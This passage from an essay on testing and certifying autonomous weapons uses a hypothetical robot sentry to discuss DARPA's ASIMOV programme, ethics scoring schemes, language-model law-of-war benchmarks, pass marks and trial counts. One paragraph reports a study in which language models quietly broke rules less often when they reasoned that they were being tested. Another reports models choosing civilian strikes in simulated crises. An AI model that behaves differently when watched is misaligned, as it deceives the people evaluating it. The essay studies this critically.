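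- The sentry recognises the listed signals. The evidence is the trials.
- The gun locks within 0.2 seconds of recognition. The evidence is a proof about the software and a measurement of the hardware.
- Nobody can loosen the rules alone. The evidence is an inspection and some determined attempts to do it.
- The simulated scenes resemble the depot. The evidence is the comparison with field trials.

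If any of these claims is false, the broad claim is in doubt, however good the evidence for the rest. The method's weakness is that an assurance case can look complete when somebody has forgotten a claim, such as that the camera lens stays free of frost.

### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

The most ambitious attempt to build such tests is probably ASIMOV, the American programme that the Washington Examiner criticised. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set out the programme's aims in a call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). DARPA wanted to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready a particular machine is to perform it. The results would go on a scale of autonomy readiness levels, modelled on the levels engineers use to describe a technology's maturity. ASIMOV concentrates on autonomous weapons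 because DARPA considers them the hardest case, but it does not build weapons or set a formal standard.

The plan had two 12-month phases. Contractors would design benchmarks and simulators, a government team would check them, and an advisory group on ethics, law and society would help define the test conditions and review the results. In the second phase, the government might collect field data to compare with the simulations. DARPA accepts that synthetic data can't fully reproduce real sensors, but says it aims to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations rather than how well they detect objects. For the sentry, this leaves out much of the problem, because the man's life depends largely on whether the software detects his raised hand.

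The agency also set targets for the benchmarks themselves. *Coverage* is the share of situations that a benchmark can score properly, and it had to reach 80% in the first phase and 95% in the second. *Repeatability* is how often the benchmark returns the correct level when a situation changes slightly, and its targets were 68% and 95%. If 50 similar scenes should receive the same score and only 30 do, repeatability is 60%. But some slight changes make a large moral difference. Moving a simulated bystander two metres may put her in the line of fire, so someone has to decide which changes should affect the score.

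DARPA suggests that testers may one day sort a weapon's decisions into "ethical" true and false positives and negatives. A false positive would be a wrongful attack by the sentry, and a false negative would be a failure to fire when the sentry should. Testers would also need access to the weapon's intermediate steps, through what the agency calls test ports, to see why it made a decision. A manufacturer that refused to reveal how its software works would struggle to take part.

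In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, the RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. The New Republic reported that the agency had budgeted $5 million for the programme, with $22 million to follow in 2025. Kitware received $3.9 million.

The teams chose different approaches. 24/7 Space News reports that CoVar represents scenarios and the commander's intent as networks of linked facts, and derives difficulty ratings from them with what CoVar calls a "mathematics of ethics". Saab and MIT use a language model to help alter scenarios step by step, making each one ethically harder for the machine. The Australian team works with Arizona State University on "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems". The team's leader, Deane-Peter Baker, says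 in Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* that earlier international discussion had stayed general, while his project evaluates particular systems. Searching for scenarios in which a machine misbehaves is a good way to find faults, but the failure rate in such a search doesn't show how often the machine would fail at the depot.

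When the contracts were announced, the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." Two full phases from that date would end around December 2026. DARPA's programme description, *ASIMOV*, gives no results or end date, and the agency does not seem to have announced whether any team went on to the second phase. The published results come from the contractors. In May 2025, Duality AI (2025) announced that it was working with the CoVar and Kitware teams. A year later, researchers from Kitware, Duality, two universities and other companies published a benchmark funded by DARPA. They don't mention ASIMOV, but they use its readiness levels, so their work is almost certainly part of the programme.

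### How Arkin and colleagues score a weapon

Arkin and colleagues, two of whom work at Lockheed Martin, designed another scoring scheme with DARPA funding. Their paper is undated, but it cites a talk from May 2024, and its contract number includes the digits of fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024. They therefore finished it no earlier than that October, and most likely in 2025.

1. They start from the claim that a weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove this directly, so they divide it into claims that the weapon follows the Pentagon's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.
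2. They keep dividing each claim until they reach ones that observations can prove. The result is an assurance case in the form of a graph.
3. They take a mission, such as the attack on the convoy near the hospital, and score its *ethical difficulty* before any trial.
4. They score the weapon's *ethical capability*, also in advance, from evidence about its abilities, design and earlier testing.
5. They simulate many variants of the mission and score the weapon's *ethical activity*, meaning what it does in them.
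6. They combine these into a level for each principle. Level 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, and level 1 means that it minimally complies with the law, as defined by a military lawyer. Higher levels stand for percentage improvements over level 1.
7. They add letters for abilities beyond the law: A for double intention, B for honour, C for "Jus ad Bellum assurance" and D for help with difficult choices.

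Level 0 is a good idea because it applies to how a machine is used, not just to the machine. The same sentry could be at level 0 in a crowded market and level 1 at the depot. The letter C is puzzling because *jus ad bellum* concerns whether going to war is just, which no sentry can assure. It may be a slip for *jus post bellum*, since the duties the paper discusses include the peace after a war.

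A 50% improvement over minimal legality is also hard to define. An attack is either lawful or unlawful, so the percentage has to measure something else. It could measure the rate of wrongful attacks. If the lawyer accepts 10 in 1,000 for level 1, then 5 in 1,000 is 50% better, but the law contains no such rate, so the lawyer would have to invent it. The percentage could instead measure civilian harm compared with the most that the law allows, but experts disagree widely about where that limit lies. A sentry that never fires would get the best possible score on both measures, so the scale would also have to count the attacks it should have made but did not.

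The principles at the top of the graph have a similar problem. Traceability, for example, mainly concerns how openly developers work and how well they document what they do. That matters when something goes wrong, but it doesn't make a machine more likely to spare a prisoner. Scoring each principle separately helps, as long as evaluators don't then average the five scores.

Arkin and colleagues give no formula for combining difficulty, capability and activity. Any formula needs weights, and choosing them is a moral decision. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) raises the same issue for a simulated autonomous weapon that has to balance protecting its own side against proportionality. It proposes a method that could derive such weights automatically, but someone would still have to defend the result to the people at risk.

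Capability scores need particular caution because they come from evidence about the design. *Ethics Readiness of Artificial Intelligence* (Adomaitis, Israel-Jost and Grinbaum, 2025) proposes a four-level scale based entirely on such evidence, which tracks how developers build ethical reflection into an AI system. That is worth knowing about a developer, but if a well-documented sentry shoots the man with his hand raised, its capability score shouldn't make up for the shot.

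### Who sets the difficulty

Whoever rates the difficulty of the test scenes can change a machine's level without changing the machine. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), the Kitware team's benchmark, lets users edit the tables that determine difficulty. The tables rate conditions such as rain, fog and altitude from 10 to 100, and a scene's difficulty is the *lowest* of its ratings, so that a success certifies the machine only up to the easiest condition it faced. This is cautious when the machine succeeds but misleading when it fails. A drone that fails to find vehicles at noon in the thickest fog appears to have failed an easy scene, because noon is the easiest time of day and gives the scene a difficulty of 10.

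A machine can raise its score by failing an easy task, because its score for a group of tasks is the lowest difficulty among the tasks it passed. In an example from Diller and colleagues, three tasks have difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. On the first run the machine passes all three and scores 30. On the second it fails the easiest and scores 50. Its average is 40, with a "confidence" of 83%. If it had passed everything both times, it would have scored 30 with a confidence of 100%. The failure lowers the confidence figure, but anyone who quotes only the score will make the worse machine look better.

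The team used the benchmark to test a simple program they wrote for a drone that searches for targets such as a mobile radar. They ran it in 215 simulated configurations. The drone identified both enemies and bystanders well and usually completed its mission. But it often failed to hold back from marking targets near civilians, even in easy scenes, which a test of recognition alone would have missed. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be.

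Diller and colleagues' simulator can also replace the camera's detections with perfect ones, which helps to locate a fault. If the sentry spares the man when it is given the detection of his raised hand but shoots him when it has to detect the hand itself, the problem is recognition. If it shoots him in both cases, the problem is in its rules. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that breaking ethical principles down into observations takes a lot of expert work, and that simulation can't show whether a physical kill switch works.

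### Testing language models on the laws of war

Armies are also considering using large language models, the software behind chatbots, as advisers that propose plans or targets. Such a model might one day help the officer in the guardroom, so several groups have tested how well these models handle the laws of war.

In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) used language models to draft 519 multiple-choice questions from American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, then checked the questions by hand. The best models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4%, and the worst averaged 81.1%. None of the models was among the strongest available in 2026. They rarely refused to answer, but any refusal counted as a failure, which is reasonable for an adviser because a refusal leaves the officer without help.

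Many of the questions test whether a model can recognise a rule. One describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and asks what mainly constrains the attack. The right answer is that the harm must not be excessive, which a model can choose without being able to judge whether 15 deaths are excessive. Another asks how quickly an official must reply to a query about a senior officer's financial disclosure. The team removed questions when reviewers disagreed about the answer, so the hardest cases are probably missing. Johns and colleagues warn that a high score does not show that a model is ready for autonomous use.

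*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to propose plans for 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6's plans complied with the relevant legal constraints 92% of the time, compared with 31% for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Compressing the smaller model to save memory reduced its compliance to 7.5%. If an army tests the full version of a model but installs a compressed one in a sentry, the test results may not apply.

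The exact percentages deserve some suspicion. Three of the nine models also acted as judges, using checklists that military law experts had written. The checklists cover proportionality, and other experts might well have set different limits for it. Li and colleagues also say they tested all the models in January and February 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-5.4, one of the nine, on 5 March. Still, the commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused equally violent ones set in the former Soviet Union. Refusing a military question therefore seems to be poor evidence of legal judgement.

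In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three models choose actions over many turns in 90 simulated crises. He does not claim to know the right strategy for each crisis, but attacks on civilian objects can be counted without knowing it. All three models made some. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.9 civilian strikes per simulation and LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47. The models also chose more harmful actions as a crisis went on, with the average simulated casualty value rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

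The third model, GPT-4o, tied for first place on the multiple-choice questions but still chose civilian targets in a simulated war. The drift towards greater harm is also a reason to make some trials at the depot last a whole night, with several false alarms and a real attack before anyone tries to surrender.

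## Setting the pass mark and the number of trials

The authority should publish the pass mark before the first trial, because anyone who sets it afterwards already knows which machines will pass. If the mark were set after the sentry had made two wrongful attacks in 3,024 scenes, whoever set it would be deciding whether the sentry passed.

### Where to set the mark

The strictest pass mark allows no wrongful attacks. Simpson and Müller use "tolerance level" to mean how reliable an engineered system has to be, and they call the level strict when it requires perfection. No number of trials can show that a machine meets a strict level. Simpson and Müller don't think morality demands a strict level if nobody can build a machine that meets it, but they allow that the law might impose one anyway, to give people a reason to prevent every death they can.

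The authority could instead measure the machine against people, either the average soldier or the best-trained ones. Sparrow faced much the same choice over recognising surrender. Schuller, a US Marine Corps officer, writes in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* that the low standards people sometimes show are widely thought not good enough for a machine. Schuller puts the ideal somewhere between human performance and perfection, which seems right but leaves a wide range to choose from.

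The pass mark might instead require the machine to be better than anything else the army could use. At the depot, the alternatives include a human guard, a gun that someone fires by remote control from the guardroom, and a taller fence. A robot sentry that easily outperformed the guard could still fail this test if the fence protected the depot better.

The remaining option is to set a fixed tolerable risk, such as one wrongful attack in 1,000 encounters. Authorities do this for bridges when they specify the load and the earthquake that a bridge must survive. This option requires no data on soldiers, but someone has to justify the number. If three people a day come near the depot, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means a wrongful attack about every eleven months, or about two a week across a hundred such sentries.

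### The Arkin test

Most of the debate has been about the comparison with soldiers. Lucas (2013) coined the name "Arkin test" for it in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*. In his version, an army may use a machine alongside soldiers or instead of them once someone has shown that it follows the laws of war and the rules of engagement at least as reliably and consistently as people do "under similar circumstances". If it follows them better and also lowers the risk to troops, using it becomes a moral duty.

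In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin described the baseline as obeying the law better than people do without performing the mission any worse. The mission requirement matters because a sentry that never fires is better than any soldier at sparing civilians.

The test is attractive partly because nobody has to settle what morality is or whether a machine can have it. Lucas says armies neither want nor need ethical machines, only safe and reliable ones whose programming conforms to the law. A farmer living near the depot would want to know whether she is safer with the sentry or with a human guard, and the test comes close to measuring that.

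Lucas holds that nobody may leave the decision to attack to a machine without human oversight. On his view, a sentry that passed the Arkin test still could not guard the depot unwatched. He also requires testers to establish numerical benchmarks for human performance beforehand, in the conditions where the machine will work. For the depot, they would have to find out how often human guards at such posts shoot people they should have spared.

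### How often soldiers get it wrong

Nobody seems to know. The main evidence on soldiers' conduct in Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) is an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, which the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team (2006) carried out between late August and early October 2006. According to an Army news release by Harben (2007), *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, this was the first time such a team had examined troops' ethics, and the aim was to improve their training. The table gives some of the results Arkin lists.

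| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking someone or by damaging property unnecessarily. Soldiers who were very angry, had seen a lot of combat or had signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Another 17% of the troops thought all noncombatants should count as insurgents. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* quotes an official who said that the troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, which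 is hard to reconcile with the 10% who reported mistreating noncombatants.

These figures are disturbing, but nobody can derive a rate of wrongful attacks from them, because they count people who did something at least once, not how often they did it. If a tenth of the troops kicked one person each, and all the troops met 1,000 civilians each, that is one kick in 10,000 meetings. If they met only 50 civilians each, it is one in 500. None of the findings in Arkin's list counts shots at people the troops were obliged to spare. Official records would not have filled the gap. The Washington Post's *Few Troops Tried For Killing Civilians*, a review of cases from June 2003 to February 2006, states that there was no accurate count of the Iraqi civilians killed by American forces.

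The average soldier's conduct also depends heavily on where he has served. Arkin cites a study of Vietnam in which all the men who had been in heavy combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of a noncombatant. The same was true of a third of the men in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat. A depot guard probably belongs with the light-combat group, so a machine guarding a depot could do better than infantry in heavy combat and still be worse than the man it replaces.

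In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller draws on psychology to argue that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions, and that no such soldier exists. He takes up a scenario that critics like, in which a soldier comes upon children playing with realistic toy guns. To spare them, the soldier must see that their mother looks frightened rather than angry, realise that the children are playing, infer that they are not taking part in the fighting, and lower his weapon in time. Heller then makes the soldier a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend die, and makes the boys fifteen. He thinks this soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake.

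Heller reports that people make almost 95% of their decisions by quick rules of thumb, and that researchers have identified more than ninety-five biases that distort judgement. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, add the effects of heat, noise, lost sleep and stress, and describe an experiment in which people holding a gun were more likely to mistake an object in someone else's hand for a gun. These findings explain why a guard might shoot the man at the tree line, but an authority can't derive an error rate from them, such as three in a thousand.

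The casualty figures they quote don't provide a rate either. They write that misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in Afghanistan, presumably meaning those inflicted by coalition forces. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles the Americans lost (77%). But that percentage is high partly because the Iraqis hit so few. If Iraqi gunners had destroyed another 73, the same 27 mistakes would have caused 25% of the losses.

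Heller is confident that machines will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers ever have. Writing with Trabucco, he is more careful, and they say that no systematic comparison exists and propose one. Researchers would list the mental tasks that a rule requires, measure people and machines on each, estimate how far both might improve, and map the situations in which each does better. One of their examples is a group of women cutting grass with sickles where the enemy has recently attacked. An observer has to recognise that the women wear ordinary clothes, that they wear no fighter's badge, that they are cutting grass rather than digging trenches, and that they hold sickles rather than rifles. If an observer gets each of these right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the observer gets all four right only 96% of the time.

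The examiner puts human guards through the same scenes as the sentry, but their results don't fill this gap. The guards have slept well and know that nobody will shoot back, so they are close to Heller's imaginary soldier. The authority can therefore compare the machine with good soldiers at their best, which is the harder standard to meet, but it has no data on the average soldier.

### What the comparison can hide

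Even perfect data on soldiers could be misleading, because commanders will tend to give machines the quiet posts. In the invented figures below, the guards do better than the machine in both easy and hard encounters.

| | Easy encounters | Hard encounters | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 19 wrongful attacks in 9,500 (0.2%) | 25 in 500 (5%) | 44 (0.44%) |
| Guards | 5 in 5,000 (0.1%) | 100 in 5,000 (2%) | 105 (1.05%) |

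The machine's overall rate is less than half the guards' only because the guards had ten times as many hard encounters. Lucas's phrase "under similar circumstances" rules out this comparison, but somebody has to decide which circumstances are similar, and an army that has already bought the machines will be tempted to decide in their favour.

Robot sentries that run the same software also share the same errors. If a human guard mistakes a walking stick carried over the shoulder for a rifle, the guard at the next depot probably won't, but a hundred sentries with that fault will make the mistake wherever people carry sticks that way. Raiders who discover the fault could use it by scaring villagers towards the gun. Engineers can correct a fault in all hundred machines overnight, faster than any army can retrain its soldiers. But they can introduce a new fault just as fast, so an average error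 rate is a poor guide to how bad the worst week could be.

A single mistake is also better evidence against a machine than against a soldier. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, accepts that soldiers break the laws of war but points out that, with rare exceptions, those who do can understand what the law requires. When a soldier shoots a man who is surrendering, the usual explanation is fear, fatigue or hatred, and few people would conclude that the soldier cannot recognise a surrender. When a machine does it, the explanation may be that it cannot recognise one.

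Another problem with the Arkin test is that it includes soldiers' crimes in the total the machine is compared with. Suppose guards wrongly shoot ten people in 10,000 encounters, six out of revenge and four by mistake. A machine that wrongly shoots eight passes the test, although it makes twice as many mistakes as the guards. The guards' revenge shootings do little to justify those extra mistakes.

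The human benchmark should leave out deliberate crimes, at least where the army could prevent them. The farmer is safer with the machine, and she may not care why a guard would have shot her. But the army could instead get rid of the guards who murder people, and it already owes her that. It can't count their murders as part of the normal risk and then take credit for reducing it.

### Who carries the risk

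Simpson and Müller think the central moral question is whether killer robots distribute risk fairly. When an army replaces its soldiers with machines, the soldiers are no longer in danger, but civilians on the other side face a new danger they never agreed to. To explore when this is fair, they discuss policies for reducing a risk that faces 20 million people. The first two policies come from the philosopher James Lenman.

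| Policy | Each person's risk of dying | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

F leads to fewer deaths than E, but only by making a million people five times more likely to die than if nobody had done anything. Lenman's principle rules this out because it requires precautions to aim at the safety of each person affected, not just at fewer deaths overall. An opponent of robot soldiers would say that an army using them imposes a policy like F on enemy civilians to protect its own soldiers.

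Simpson and Müller reply that robots can be like G. They compare the risk of unjust death that civilians would face from an army of soldiers, *r*₁, with the risk from an army that includes robots, *r*₂. If *r*₂ is lower than *r*₁, everyone's risk falls, though the soldiers' falls further. Their analogy is a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam creates a new danger because it could burst, but the villagers have reason to accept it if it drowns fewer of them than the floods did. H would be fairer than G, but the army can't choose H because it can't share its soldiers' safety with the villagers.

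They conclude that *r*₂ must be lower than *r*₁ and also as low as technology allows, so the stricter condition sets the pass mark. Saving soldiers' lives does not excuse a higher risk to civilians. Under the second condition, the mark changes as technology improves, so a sentry that was good enough last year may fail this year because someone has built a better one.

The argument is good if the army would have been there anyway. If the army guards this valley only because machines are cheap, then without them the villagers would have faced no gun, and *r*₁ is zero. Simpson and Müller acknowledge a related worry, that such weapons may make war too likely, and don't claim to have answered it.

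Under their principle, an examiner must also do more than compare averages. Suppose guards expose each of 1,000 villagers to a yearly risk of 10 in 10,000. The sentry cuts this to 2 in 10,000 for 900 of them but raises it to 40 in 10,000 for 100 shepherds, whose staffs look like rifles at night. The average falls to 5.8 in 10,000, so the sentry looks much safer, but for the shepherds this is policy F. To rule it out, the authority needs a separate pass mark for each group that the machine might confuse with fighters.

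### Counting the trials

Suppose the sentry makes a wrongful attack with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given rate with 95% confidence, the examiner needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.**

In other words, *n* clean trials show that the rate is probably below about 3/*n*.

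| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

One wrongful attack raises the middle figure to about 4,740, and two raise it to about 6,300. The sentry with two wrongful attacks in 3,024 scenes therefore fails a mark of 1 in 1,000, because although its observed rate is only 0.7 in 1,000, the trials can't rule out a true rate of up to about 2 in 1,000.

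"95% confidence" means that a machine with a true rate of exactly 1 wrongful attack in 1,000 trials would get through 2,995 trials by luck about one time in twenty. If its manufacturer may keep entering it until it passes, ten attempts give it a 40% chance of passing. The authority should therefore limit the attempts and count every one. A manufacturer who repairs a fault halfway through must also start again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different machine. A much safer machine can also fail, since one that makes a wrongful attack only once in 10,000 trials has a 26% chance of making at least one in 2,995.

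These figures cover all the scenes combined. The plan has 144 kinds of scene but only 21 runs of each, and 21 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 13%. The sentry could therefore pass with a perfect record and still shoot one in eight men who stand at the tree line at dusk with a rifle in one hand and the other hand raised. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each kind separately would take more than 430,000 trials. In practice, the authority has to choose the few kinds that matter most, test those heavily, and rely on other evidence for the rest.

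Comparing the sentry with guards takes more trials than testing it alone, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose guards wrongly shoot in 2% of scenes and the sentry in 1%. The examiner wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and at most a 5% chance of reporting one, in either direction, if there is none. The usual approximation gives the number of trials for each group:

**n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.**

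The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If the rates are ten times lower, at 1 and 2 in 1,000, each group needs about 23,500 trials. An army is unlikely to stage 23,500 surrenders to test its guards, and having the same ten guards repeat the scenes would not give independent results.

Finding no significant difference between the sentry and a guard doesn't show that the sentry is as good, because the examiner may have run too few trials to detect a difference. If each goes through 20 scenes without a mistake, either could still have an error rate of nearly 14%. To show that the sentry is as good, the examiner has to state beforehand how much worse it could be and still count as equal, then run enough trials to rule out a larger gap.

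### When almost everyone is a civilian

A rate measured on the test range also depends on the mix of fighters and civilians there. Attackers appear in most of the staged scenes, but nearly everyone who walks past the depot is a farmer. The sentry in the earlier example correctly identifies 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians. If one person in 50 is a fighter, among 5,000 people it flags 99 of the 100 fighters and 49 of the 4,900 civilians, so about a third of the people it flags are civilians.

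To reduce the share of civilians among the people it flags to one in a hundred while still catching 99 fighters, the sentry could flag only one of the 4,900 civilians. Its accuracy with civilians would have to rise from 99% to about 99.98%, and showing this would take about 14,700 trials with civilians in which it flagged none of them. A sentry that responds to a flag by first giving a warning or calling the guardroom will harm far fewer people than it flags.

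### The price of holding fire

A sentry can always make fewer wrongful attacks by firing less, so the authority also needs a pass mark for how many lawful targets the sentry misses. Human performance may be a low standard here. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though 80% had the chance. Historians have since questioned those figures, but if they are roughly right, a sentry that stops half the raiders might do better than many human guards.

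Whoever sets the two marks has to decide how many missed raiders are as bad as one wrongful attack. Suppose 980 civilians and 20 raiders approach the depot. On its cautious setting, the sentry shoots one civilian and lets six raiders through. On its bold setting, it shoots ten civilians and stops every raider. The bold setting stops six more raiders but shoots nine more civilians, so it is better only if missing a raider is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful attack.

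The harm from a miss depends on what the raider does next. If one in ten raiders who get through kills a guard, a miss causes 0.1 deaths on average, and the cautious setting is clearly better. If one in ten blows up a barracks and kills the 20 people inside, a miss causes two deaths on average, and the bold setting is better. This comparison treats killing a farmer as no worse than failing to save a soldier. Many people would count the killing as worse, since the army does it itself and the farmer has done nothing to make herself a target. If they count it as twice as bad, the bold setting is worse again, because nine wrongful attacks then count as 18 deaths, compared with 12 from the six misses.

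The authority should do this calculation once, in public, and use it to set two separate pass marks. The marks apply only to posts where a miss would do about the same harm, so passing for a barracks does not qualify a sentry to guard a store of blankets.

### Reliable at what, and for whom

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues more generally that it only makes sense to call a weapon reliable for a given task and a particular user. A rifle that never jams in a laboratory may jam in a sandy desert, and it will jam less often for a marine who regularly clears out the sand. A missile that homes in on the strongest radio source is working as designed when it hits a civilian transmitter, and the fault lies with whoever fired it in an area with civilian transmitters.

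The sentry's users at the depot include the soldiers who wipe its lens, update its map and answer its calls to the guardroom. If the manufacturer's engineers look after it during the trials, the results show how well it performs under their care. The authority should give it to an ordinary crew with ordinary training, and preferably to several crews, to see whether the results change much from one crew to another.

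The article also says that nobody can directly compare a machine's reliability at a task with a person's. Taken literally, that would rule out the Arkin test. But the article recommends comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use traditional ones, which seems to be what the Arkin test should have compared. The farmer faces either a guardroom of soldiers who have the sentry or the same soldiers with rifles.

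For the depot, then, the authority might adopt a mark like this:

- With an ordinary crew, the sentry makes no wrongful attack in 2,995 scenes that an examiner draws at random from the mix of people and weather at the depot.
- It makes none in another 299 scenes for each group it might mistake for fighters, such as shepherds, children and people carrying tools.
- It stops at least 19 in 20 of the raiders who attack.
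- Soldiers with the sentry make no more wrongful attacks than the same soldiers without it, in scenes of equal difficulty.

The 299 scenes rule out only a rate of 1 in 100 for shepherds, ten times the rate that the first line rules out for people in general. Testing ten such groups to the general standard would add almost 27,000 trials. An authority that can't run that many would have to tell the shepherds that it knows less about their safety than about everyone else's, or keep the sentry away from their path.

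## Granting, limiting and withdrawing the certificate

Suppose the sentry passes by making no wrongful attack in 2,995 scenes, sparing every shepherd and stopping enough raiders. The authority then knows how one version of the software behaved near one depot, among people following a script. The army wants to use the sentry for years, against people trying to defeat it, and whoever writes the certificate has to allow for that difference.

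### What a passed test leaves open

The trials will miss some situations because they are rare or nobody thought of them. A wedding party might fire into the air on the road past the depot, or a flood might drive a whole village up against the fence. Even if examiners draw their scenes at random from everything that happens at the depot, a situation that arises once in 5,000 encounters has a 55% chance of appearing in none of the 2,995 scenes. If each sentry meets three visitors a day, one sentry will face that situation about every four and a half years, and a hundred sentries will face it about every 17 days.

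The sentry could lock its gun whenever a scene looks unlike anything in its trials. This safeguard is worth requiring, but it works only if the software can detect that a scene is unfamiliar. The software may miss the difference at a wedding, for example, because a man with a rifle there looks much like any other man with a rifle.

An error rate measured on ordinary visitors is a poor guide to how the sentry will perform against raiders, who can test it every night for weaknesses. They can send one man to the tree line to learn how long the warning lasts and which gestures lock the gun. After a month, they will attack in whichever way worked best. The authority can hire its own raiders, give them the requirement sheet and pay them for every break-in or wrongful shot they cause. They will probably find some faults, but if they find none, that shows only that this team couldn't beat the sentry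 in the time it had.

An enemy may want the gun to kill the wrong person. In a letter to the Pentagon, the US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating "hastily fielded systems", because the United States could then lose its bases or overflight rights abroad. Raiders who wanted to turn the villagers against the garrison could pay a boy to carry a length of pipe along the fence at dusk, hoping the gun would mistake it for a weapon and shoot him.

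A software repair can introduce new faults. If engineers retrain the sentry so that it stops mistaking walking sticks for rifles, it may become worse at recognising white flags, because in a trained system both abilities can depend on the same numbers. But if every repair required weeks of new trials, the army would be tempted to leave faults alone. The assurance case can shorten these trials because it records which claims depend on which part of the machine. When only the recognition software has changed, the proof about the governor still holds, and examiners can concentrate on recognition.

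A trained system may also behave differently in tests than in real use, without any intent to deceive, if something distinguishes the two. On the range the sentry carries a laser, which weighs less than a gun. If its designers trained it mostly on the range, it could learn to be careful only when the mount is light. Designers can also do this on purpose, as Volkswagen's engineers did when they programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests.

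*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured the effect in language models. It looked for covert actions, such as quietly breaking a rule or withholding information. The models took fewer of these actions when they treated the situation as a test in their written reasoning than when they didn't. The sentry's recognition software is much simpler than these models, but the officer in the guardroom may one day get advice from a language model.

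A trial on the job would avoid some of these problems. The army could post the sentry at the depot for three months with its gun locked, leave the guarding to soldiers, and record every time the sentry would have fired. The software must have no way of detecting the lock. The trial would show how the sentry treats real farmers in real weather, but it would probably include few surrenders, if any.

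### From gaps to clauses

The most important clause sets out the operating conditions, meaning the places, times, targets and circumstances for which the certificate is valid. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, shows why by comparing two weapons that can't tell a fighter from a civilian. Many states have banned anti-personnel landmines, but hardly anyone objects to the Phalanx, a gun that fires automatically at missiles approaching a warship. The difference is where they work, since anyone may step on a mine, but almost nothing except a missile comes at a warship low and fast over the sea. A certificate for the Phalanx would therefore have to specify that it is valid for use at sea.

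Someone also has to enforce the certificate's conditions once the army owns the gun, and the manufacturer is badly placed to do it. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" in early 2026 against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. In June, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security that, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. It is safer to build the conditions into the sentry, so that the gun locks itself when one is not met.

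The certificate needs a time limit because conditions can change after the gun is certified. A school may open near the depot, or frost may scratch the lens. Better machines also come onto the market, and on Simpson and Müller's principle the army should then expect more of its sentry gun. A limit of twelve months would take the gun through every season once.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, has a useful list of triggers for retesting. It requires a new review of an approved weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments or targets, or to the enemy's expected countermeasures, fundamentally alter the risks.

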